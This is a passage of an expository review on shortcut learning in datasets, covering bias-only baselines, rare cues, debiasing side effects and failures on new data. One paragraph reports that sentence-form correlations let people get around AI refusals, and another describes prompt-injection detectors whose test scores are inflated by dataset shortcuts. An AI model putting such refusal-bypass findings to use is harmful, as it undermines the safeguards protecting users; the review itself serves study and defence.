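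In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) searched VQA v2, a dataset of questions about photos, for simple rules that predict an answer from words in the question and objects in the picture. One rule answers "tennis" whenever the question contains "what" and "sport" and the picture contains a racket. It is right for 98% of the 667 training examples it applies to, but it fails when someone asks which sport the field in the background is for.

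About 90% of the 1.12 million rules combine words with objects. That percentage overstates the problem, since there are far more possible combinations than single words or objects, and many of the rules overlap. The effect on models is stronger evidence of the problem. One rule answers "skateboarding" if the question contains "what", "this" and "sport" and the picture shows a skateboard. Two models given both the question and the picture gave that answer for all 31 validation examples that fit the rule, including the four for which it was wrong. A question-only model never gave it and mostly answered "baseball", so its errors would not have revealed the rule.

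Dancette and colleagues also tested seven debiasing methods, most of them designed to counter shortcuts in the question. On the 63,298 validation questions where every applicable rule gives a wrong answer, none of the methods raised accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

### Shortcuts that a weak model can't learn

Giving the model both sentences may not help if the model is too simple. A linear classifier that scores each word for each label and adds up the scores cannot learn the code table, even when its input includes both code words.

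The classifier can't score the correct label above the others in all nine combinations. Each code word occurs once with each label, so it contributes each of its three scores exactly once to the correct labels' total. Replacing entailment with neutral, neutral with contradiction, and contradiction with entailment makes every label wrong, but each code word still contributes each score once, so the total is unchanged. If the correct label always scored higher, its total would be higher too. Training doesn't produce even a partial solution, because the loss is lowest when the classifier gives every label a probability of one third.

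A larger network can learn the table, but very brief training may end before it does, because networks tend to learn single informative features before combinations of features.

The SWAG dataset shows the risk of relying on weak models to certify a dataset. Its makers chose wrong answers that a group of partial-input and other simple classifiers could not distinguish from the right ones. BERT, a stronger model given the full input, then solved the dataset easily. Feng and colleagues conclude that such filtering can produce data just difficult enough to defeat the filters. Some of BERT's success may have been real skill, but RoBERTa could answer most of the questions without the opening text, so shortcuts had probably survived.

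### Shortcuts too rare for the sample

Suppose that 0.1% of the examples in MNLI contain a cue that always goes with the same label. The training set has 392,702 examples, so about 393 contain the cue. Li and colleagues trained DBR's small classifier on random samples of 1,000 to 3,000 examples:

| Sample size | Expected examples with the cue | Chance of none | Chance of at most one |
|---|---|---|---|
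| 1,000 | 1 | 37% | 74% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 14% | 41% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5% | 20% |

Two occurrences of a word are hardly any evidence that it predicts a label. When three labels are equally common, a word that occurs twice will have the same label both times in a third of cases by chance alone, and a sample of 2,000 sentence pairs contains many such words.

If a cue appears in only 0.1% of examples, even a model that learns it perfectly will score barely higher. Without the cue, the model would guess right on a third of those examples, so learning it raises accuracy by two thirds of 0.1%, or about 0.07 percentage points. On 10,000 test examples, that is about seven more correct answers, while the standard error of the number correct is about 47.

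In SNLI, the word "nobody" is rare but strongly predicts contradiction. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, found it in either sentence of 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other examples, out of 549,367. A sample of 2,000 examples would include about nine with the word, probably enough for a model to learn the shortcut. But learning it could add less than 0.3 points to the model's accuracy.

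Cues this rare can still matter because they can add up. If 300 perfect cues each occurred in a different 0.1% of the examples, they would cover 30% of the dataset. A model that had learned them all and guessed on the rest would score 53%, but a model trained on 2,000 examples would have seen each cue only about twice.

A single rare cue can also affect a fully trained model. In *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022) added a fixed noise pattern to a few training images of one class. One to three altered images among 50,000 or more were enough for networks to associate the pattern with the class. Accuracy hardly changed on ordinary test images but dropped significantly on images with the pattern. Patterns spread over the whole image generally had a stronger effect than small ones. A word in a sentence may behave differently from either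 kind of pattern.

Counting finds rare cues better than training a weak model on a sample does. Dancette and colleagues kept rules with as few as about eight supporting examples. But counting works only for cues that someone can define in advance, such as words, phrases or recognizable objects.

### Informative features that leave accuracy unchanged

On a dataset with unbalanced labels, even a common cue may have no effect on a bias-only model's accuracy. Suppose that 85% of the examples are labeled "not entailed". Half of the examples contain a certain word, and 70% of those have this label, compared with 100% of the rest. The word is informative, but "not entailed" is the best guess with or without it, so a model that uses only this word can score at most 85%, the same as the majority baseline.

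The model's probabilities would reveal the cue. The word provides 0.17 bits of usable information out of the 0.61 bits needed to determine the label. The AUC would also reveal it. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score for "entailed" to a random entailed example than to a random example with the other label. It is 0.5 for a model that has learned nothing and would be 0.79 here.

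*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports a similar problem in a test of trained image classifiers. The images contained eight shortcuts that usually pointed to the same label. Changing one shortcut rarely changed the classifier's answer because the other seven still pointed to the original label, so a test that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs. A test that measured how much the classifier's scores changed found all eight.

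### Clean words and biased phrases

Researchers sometimes remove the shortcuts that a bias-only model has found and treat the lower score as a sign of success. Serrano and colleagues tried something similar with single words. They weighted every training example so that the examples containing any given word would be divided as evenly as possible among the labels. For SNLI, they did this for 3,866 words at once.

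They then measured how far the label distributions for single words, and for a random sample of 200 two-word phrases, were from balanced:

| Dataset | Words, before | Words, after | Phrases, before | Phrases, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

The task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. In all three datasets, the words became more balanced and the phrases less so. On MNLI, the method failed even for words, which were already nearly balanced.

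If the balancing had worked perfectly, a linear word classifier would have found nothing in the reweighted data, for the same reason that it can't learn the code table. Its score would have been low even though the shortcuts in the phrases were stronger.

Models trained on the reweighted data still seemed to use the words. Serrano and colleagues compared accuracy on test examples where a word appears with its usual label and on those where it appears with a different one. For RoBERTa models trained on reweighted SNLI or QQP, the probability of such a large gap arising by chance was at most about 1 in 80,000. The evidence was weaker than before reweighting, and QNLI showed no clear gap. Some of the gap may not come from using the words, since examples with an unusual label are sometimes poorly written or wrongly labeled.

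*Men Also Do Laundry* (2022) similarly reports that, for images, methods that reduce bias from single attributes can increase bias from combinations of attributes.

Removing one shortcut can also make another more harmful. In Alavi's simplified model, a classifier adds the evidence from the genuine feature and each shortcut. Suppose a bird's shape counts for 2, the background for 1.5 and a watermark for 2.5. If only the watermark is misleading, the total is $2 + 1.5 - 2.5 = 1$, and the answer is right. If training no longer rewards using the background, the total falls to $2 - 2.5 = -0.5$, and the answer is wrong.

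This effect was milder in real photos. After Alavi made the background uninformative in training, accuracy on bird photos where only the watermark was misleading fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Removing the background cue was still worthwhile, because accuracy on the worst-affected group of images rose from 66.5% to 93.4%.

### What a failed test rules out

A low score is still useful, and Feng and colleagues themselves call partial-input models valuable sanity checks. If a hypothesis-only model fails on a new NLI dataset, that is good evidence that the dataset's writers didn't leave giveaways as common as SNLI's, because the same kind of model finds those easily. The failure rules out shortcuts of the kind the test was designed to find, provided they are strong enough for it to detect.

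We can estimate how common a cue can be without being detected. With three balanced labels, a perfect cue in a share $q$ of the examples raises accuracy by $\frac{2}{3}q$ if the model learns it. If the model scores exactly one third on 10,000 test examples, the 95% interval extends about 0.9 points above that, so the result is compatible with a perfect cue in up to 1.4% of the examples. With 230 test examples, the limit is 9%. Weaker cues can be more common and still go undetected.

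The calculation assumes that the model would have learned the cue. Researchers can test this by planting artificial cues of different frequencies in copies of the dataset, and they can repeat the training in case some runs fail. A careful report might then read: "In five runs, a hypothesis-only model trained on 2,000 examples did not beat the majority baseline on 10,000 new examples. It did learn a planted word that appeared in 5% of the hypotheses, but not one that appeared in 1%. We did not test for word overlap or other cues that involve the premise."

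*Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), which introduces a benchmark about spatial facts, comes close to this standard. Its text-only check produced an accuracy and an AUC of 0.5. The paper lists this check separately from others, such as shuffling the video frames, for which the data was ready but no models had yet been scored. It also states which task levels the audit covered and warns against extending the results to the rest.

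## What a high score shows about the features and about models trained on the data

A high score from a bias-only model is often read as a warning that models trained on the dataset will fail in practice. Getting from the score to the failure takes four steps:

1. The features given to the bias-only model predict the label in this dataset.
2. They are not legitimate evidence for the label.
3. A full-input model trained on the dataset will rely on them.
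4. That model will therefore fail on other data.

A bias-only model tests only the first step, and only if no leaked labels inflated its accuracy. The other steps need separate evidence.

### Whether a predictive word is a shortcut

If DBR's three-word classifier were trained on film reviews like Li and colleagues' example, which calls a movie "excellent", it would probably do well, because reviewers use words like "excellent" to state their opinion. But it would be odd to call "excellent" a shortcut when the task is to identify that opinion.

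Li and colleagues distinguish "genuine" words, whose link to the label a model should learn, from "spurious" ones, whose link does not hold on other data. Their method does not separate the two. The shortcut degree even makes DBR more likely to mask a genuine word like "excellent", because a word that strongly indicates the label makes the small classifier confident.

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest view. They argue that in a language understanding task every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, including the one between "amazing" and positive reviews. "Amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone. They therefore want $p(y \mid x_i)$ to be the same for all labels $y$, for every word $x_i$.

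They also model how data depart from this ideal. Imagine an annotator who draws examples from a perfectly balanced source with two labels. Whenever a certain word appears in a negative example, the annotator discards the example with probability $r$ and draws again. Among the examples that contain the word, the share of positive ones becomes

$$\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

If the annotator discards half of the unwanted examples, the share is 67%. Collecting more data the same way leaves it at 67% and only makes the imbalance easier to detect. Their statistical test flags a word that occurs $n$ times if its share exceeds

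$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{2\sqrt{n}}.$$

A strict correction for 28,000 different words requires a threshold of about $z = 5$. To reach $z = 5$, a word that occurs 100 times must occur with the same label 75% of the time, but one that occurs 10,000 times needs only 52.5%. In the version of the test for SNLI's three labels, "for" and "to" had the strongest evidence of a link to "neutral".

Eisenstein (2022) replies in *Informativeness and Invariance* with the example "the pizza was amazing". Both "pizza" and "amazing" may predict a positive label if the reviewers like pizza. But other reviewers could easily dislike pizza, whereas they are unlikely to use "amazing" as a criticism. The sentiment also stays the same if "pizza" is replaced with "movie", but reverses if "amazing" is replaced with "greasy".

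Eisenstein then works out what it would take for no single word to be informative. In a toy language, every sentence has a subject, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective. Suppose writers negate the verb in 10% of both positive and negative sentences. The verb on its own then carries no information about sentiment, but a favorable adjective goes with a positive sentence 90% of the time. To make both the verb and the adjective uninformative, writers would have to negate exactly half their sentences. Changing either one would still reverse the sentiment, so a word can affect the label even when it doesn't predict the label on its own.

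Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, make a related distinction with two probabilities. Let $Y(X_i = x_i)$ be the label that an example would have if feature $X_i$ had the value $x_i$. Averaged over contexts, the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are

$$\text{PN} = p\big(Y(X_i \neq x_i) \neq y \mid X_i = x_i,\, Y = y\big),$$

$$\text{PS} = p\big(Y(X_i = x_i) = y \mid X_i \neq x_i,\, Y \neq y\big).$$

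PN is the chance that the label changes when the feature is replaced, and PS is the chance that adding the feature produces the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" has a high PN and a low PS. If the premise says that a price differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the hypothesis says that it "will not grow", nobody can find the label without reading "not", but adding "not" to a random hypothesis won't reliably produce a contradiction. A model should therefore use "not" together with the rest of the pair.

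An experiment by Joshi and colleagues supports treating the two kinds of feature differently. They gradually erased information about a feature from RoBERTa's internal representations. Accuracy on the task hardly changed when the feature was a planted "!!" at the end of the hypothesis, but accuracy on the hardest group of examples fell sharply when the feature was word overlap.

Part of this disagreement is about purpose. Gardner and colleagues accept that using "amazing" helps in sorting film reviews, but object to it in a test of whether a machine understands language. Their standard is reasonable for judging a benchmark, because passing by spotting single words doesn't show that a system can combine them. But it is too strict as a rule for training. A model that learned to disregard "excellent" would be worse at sorting reviews, and Eisenstein's example shows that natural text will almost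 never meet the standard.

The director's name, "not" and "excellent" can all raise a bias-only model's accuracy in the same way, so the score doesn't show which of them are legitimate features. Deciding that requires examining the features and knowing the task, as Eisenstein concludes. A word can also be only partly legitimate. "Not" changes what a hypothesis means, but it is so common in MNLI's contradictions partly because crowdworkers found negation an easy way to write them.

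### Whether a trained model follows the context

Even a feature that is clearly a shortcut may have little influence on a model that is given the whole example. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare such a model to a person who learns a task from examples that make cheating possible. The person has to cheat to get the answers right when the relevant context is hidden, but may learn to do the task properly when they can see everything.

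They tested this with 600 examples, half of them from SNLI. They started from examples that a model could label correctly from the hypothesis alone, or by treating the pair as a bag of words and short phrases. Then they rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. In one original pair, the premise describes a little girl walking an ox through a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis that she is riding it in a desert. In the edited premise, she sits on the ox as it carries her through the Sahara, which entails the same hypothesis. A model that relies only on the hypothesis would keep the old answer and be wrong.

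RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI data and given both sentences, mostly followed the edits:

| Original label | Accuracy after a change to entailment | To neutral | To contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The other 300 examples came from a related task, deciding whether new information makes a hypothesis more or less likely. After the edits, RoBERTa got 75% to 76% of these right. The bag-of-words model scored 16% on the SNLI examples and 24.3% on the others. Both scores are well below chance, as expected of a model that often repeats the old label.

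These results refute the idea that a model trained on SNLI can't learn to use the premise, but they don't show that it ignores shortcuts. RoBERTa scored 91% on SNLI's ordinary test set and averaged 73% on the edited examples, and shortcuts may account for some of that gap. Each cell in the table is based on only 50 examples, but 42% is too far below the other figures to be due to chance. In the second task, Srikanth and Rudinger also found a small group of examples on which the model stayed confident in the old label. They conclude that a strong partial-input score is a warning sign that the full-input model might be ignoring the context, but doesn't prove that it is.

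Gardner and colleagues had reported seemingly stronger evidence of reliance, but only from single-word inputs. They gave a model trained on SNLI a single word as one sentence and left the other sentence empty. Words that the statistical test linked to a label raised that label's probability by 8 to 15 points more than the most weakly linked words did. The model had no other information to use, and as they acknowledge, it may treat the same word differently in a complete sentence.

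### Editing the suspected feature

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes two direct tests of what a model relies on. A sensitivity test makes a small change that should alter the label, as Srikanth and Rudinger did. An invariance test changes something that shouldn't affect the label and checks whether the prediction stays the same.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated the second kind for text. A language model proposes suspicious patterns and writes each one as a short piece of code that finds every example containing it. After statistical tests on two separate parts of the data, another language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and a third checks the result. If the trained classifier then gives the label associated with the pattern a clearly lower probability, it was relying on the pattern or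 on something removed with it.

On MNLI, ten patterns passed the statistical tests. BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six, although both had trained on the same data. Three patterns linked to contradiction affected BERT but not RoBERTa. Neither model relied on the combination of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, even though the odds of contradiction were ten times as high when it was present.

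An edit that removes one pattern often removes others too, so the measured effect can exceed the pattern's own contribution. The check on meaning is also imperfect; in a manual audit, 94 of 100 accepted edits had kept the correct label.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tried the method on film reviews, where patterns in the wording strongly predicted sentiment. They could test 13 of these patterns, and removing them hardly changed BERT's predictions. They see this as the right outcome, because the task is about sentiment words. But the result doesn't show that BERT ignores sentiment words. The edits had to preserve the sentiment, so a review that lost one word of praise presumably kept or gained another, and BERT could depend heavily on praise without depending on any particular word.

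### Shortcut testing in medical imaging

Some features are harder to edit than words. A patient's age affects many parts of an X-ray, and it can be legitimate evidence, since many diseases become more common with age. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) therefore varies how much information about age a model's internal representation contains.

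Their model detects effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, from chest X-rays. They added a second output that predicts the patient's age from the same internal features. During training, they could strengthen the signal from this output, which made the features contain more information about age, or reverse it, which removed such information. They trained 125 models, five for each of 25 settings. To measure how much each model encoded age, they froze its features and trained a simple predictor to predict age from them. The predictor's average error could range from about 6 years, the error of a model built to predict age, to about 14 years, the error of always guessing the average age.

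They then checked whether the models that encoded age more strongly were also less fair, meaning that their error rates varied more with the patient's age. A consistent relationship would indicate a shortcut. They repeated the test on versions of the data with a larger age difference between patients with and without effusion, and with almost none:

| Training data | Correlation between age encoding and unfairness |
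|---|---|
| Original (patients with effusion 3 years older on average) | 0.22 |
| Biased (11 years older) | 0.67 |
| Balanced | Not significant |

The amount of age information a model encoded was by itself a poor predictor of how much its performance varied with age. Among models that encoded age about equally well, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of life after training on the balanced data and by 47% after training on the biased data.

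Training a bias-only model to predict effusion from age alone would measure the dataset itself. Its accuracy could not reveal differences among the 125 X-ray models, because they all learned from the same data. Shortcut testing instead involves changing the X-ray models and observing how their errors change.

The two approaches can give different results. In a collection of skin photos, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, so age alone should predict acne much better than it predicts effusion. The skin model encoded age strongly and was less likely to recognize acne in older patients. Yet changing how strongly it encoded age had no significant effect on fairness, so the unfairness probably had another cause, such as acne looking different in older people. The correlations in the original data were close, though, at 0.18 for acne and 0.22 for effusion, and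 only the second was statistically significant.

The test also helps judge whether a model's use of a feature is legitimate. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues count the use of age or race as a shortcut only if it makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance. They found a shortcut involving race for enlarged hearts, where some of the models they had trained were fairer than the original and just as accurate. For effusion in the original data, removing information about age improved fairness slightly but reduced overall performance, which suggests that some of that information was useful.

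### Whether large language models still use the cues

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight large language models newer than BERT and RoBERTa, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7, by removing words from the sentences. Because the models may have been trained on MNLI, the researchers also had two other language models write new pairs based on Wikipedia text from after September 1, 2026, and volunteers checked the labels. Some of the new pairs imitated MNLI's style, while others avoided its best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions.

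| New pairs | Accuracy on complete sentences | Share of above-chance performance kept without nouns | Share kept with only nouns and verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI style | 98–100% | 50–75% | 42–59% |
| Without the cues | 93–98% | 37–57% | 62–74% |

All eight models did better on the MNLI-style pairs when the nouns were removed, which leaves words like "not" in place. The advantage reversed in all seven models tested with only nouns and verbs, which removes those words. Large language models can evidently use the old cues, but they don't need them, because with complete sentences they did almost as well when the cues were missing.

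The experiment can't show how much the models use the cues in complete text, because a model given text without nouns has to use whatever remains. The two sets of pairs also differ in other ways, including the length of the hypotheses, and usually only one volunteer checked each pair. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also trained a simple hypothesis-only classifier, which scored 54.3% on MNLI, about the same as similar classifiers in 2018. The dataset's shortcuts are still as strong as they were then, although the models people now test on it are much better at working without them.

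None of these eight models was fine-tuned on MNLI for the experiment, so the results don't directly test the third step. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) comes closer, because it fine-tuned language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on data with spurious correlations of varying strength. When the correlations were stronger, the models were worse at recalling facts about people they had learned about, and they less often declined to answer questions about people they had not learned about. Both effects appeared across the range of sizes, but all of these models are very small by current standards.

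*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that larger models trained to follow instructions rely on correlations between a sentence's grammatical form and its subject area, and that people can exploit this to get around refusals. For GPT-4o and Llama 4, the explanation is uncertain because nobody outside the companies could confirm that the models had trained on the data containing the correlation. The experiments also left out models that reason before answering, which may behave differently. In tests by Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, seven models kept far more of their performance without nouns on MNLI than on ANLI, a dataset that people wrote to fool NLI models. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned first, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI. This is at most weak evidence of a difference, since it comes from one model tested on 400 examples per task.

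### Whether the model fails on other data

A model that relies on a shortcut fails only on data where the shortcut stops working. How badly it fails depends on which other data one tests it on, and that choice can affect the result more than the model does.

Joshi and colleagues showed this with pairs whose premise contains most of the hypothesis's words but does not entail the hypothesis. BERT correctly labeled 12.9% of such pairs in HANS and 82.5% in MNLI's development set. A large RoBERTa model correctly labeled 56.2% and 93.6%. HANS also tests passives and words like "probably", which are rare in MNLI, so a model can fail there because it never learned the grammar. The low scores on HANS are real failures, but they overstate how much word overlap hurts accuracy on more ordinary text.

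*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports a failure in more practical conditions. Fomin trained classifiers to recognize malicious prompts, such as requests for harmful information or hidden instructions meant to hijack an AI agent. The classifiers' inputs were the internal states of a language model as it processed each prompt. The data consisted of 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Six contained only malicious prompts, and five contained only harmless ones, including ordinary company emails.

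This creates an obvious shortcut, because a model that recognizes the source can often infer the label. Based on the published label counts, a bias-only model given only each prompt's source dataset would be right about 90% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the most common label. The source is also easy to recognize. A linear classifier identified it with 96.6% accuracy from features designed to be interpretable and 89.1% from the raw internal states.

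Fomin then compared two ways of testing. In the usual one, the training and test prompts come from the same datasets. In the other, the classifier trains on all datasets except one and is tested on the one left out. With Llama 3.1 8B as the underlying model, the AUC fell from 0.996 to 0.912. For the three other language models in the main comparison, it fell by 8 to 16.5 points. Six datasets had official test sets, which allow a comparison of accuracy:

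| Dataset | Accuracy when training included the dataset | Accuracy when training excluded it |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples of prompts, so the gaps are approximate. Still, a company that trusted the usual test would badly overestimate how well its classifier handles unfamiliar attacks.

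Fomin doesn't attribute the whole gap to the shortcut. Removing 14 features that looked like dataset shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Removing the directions in the internal states that best identified the datasets lowered accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.75 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect, so some of the information that identifies a dataset also seems to help recognize attacks. The excluded datasets may also contain unfamiliar kinds of attack, which would be hard even for a classifier that used no shortcuts. The dataset with the largest gap in the table, jayavibhav, is half malicious and half harmless, so the gap isn't limited to datasets with a single label.

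### When debiasing shifts the reliance

Even if a shortcut did cause the failure, a model trained to avoid it may switch to another, as Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) show in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* They built six small tasks and planted two shortcuts in each. They debiased BERT against one and treated the other as hidden. In the synonym task, for example, a model has to decide whether "What the group hate most is the sickness" entails the same sentence with "illness" in place of "sickness". The known shortcut replaces "hate" with "like" or "love", depending on the label. The hidden one adds an opening phrase to both sentences, and the phrases match only when the label is entailment.

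One of their methods was the reweighting scheme that gives less weight to examples the shortcut can solve. It worked as intended on the known shortcut. Before debiasing, BERT's predictions agreed with that shortcut 85% to 99% of the time, and afterwards about half the time, which is what chance would produce. The hidden shortcut became more influential in every task:

| Task | Agreement with the hidden shortcut, before | After | Accuracy without shortcuts, before | After |
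|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two numbers | 53% | 59% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| Compare two sums | 61% | 90% | 83.0% | 80.1% |
| Check divisibility | 69% | 99.5% | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| Recognize synonyms | 75% | 99.9% | 67.6% | 67.1% |
| Follow "and" and "or" | 64% | 90% | 100% | 99.7% |
| Work out what a pronoun refers to | 73% | 100% | 50.2% | 51.1% |

Multiplying the two models' probabilities during training also increased reliance on the hidden shortcut in all six tasks. A third method, which makes the model less confident on biased examples, increased reliance in three tasks and reduced it in the other three. The shift is therefore common but does not always occur, and models may switch more easily to planted shortcuts than to those in real data.

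A test set built against the shortcuts that a bias-only model uses will show an improvement even if the main model now relies on different ones. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a bias-only model to guide debiasing. In the synonym task, debiasing would have looked completely successful on a test of the known shortcut, although accuracy on examples without shortcuts fell by half a point.

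Ravichander and colleagues also ran the tasks with no shortcut other than the known one. In the pronoun task, debiasing removed BERT's reliance on that shortcut, but accuracy on examples without it stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. BERT had not learned to work out what the pronouns referred to, and debiasing did not teach it to do so.
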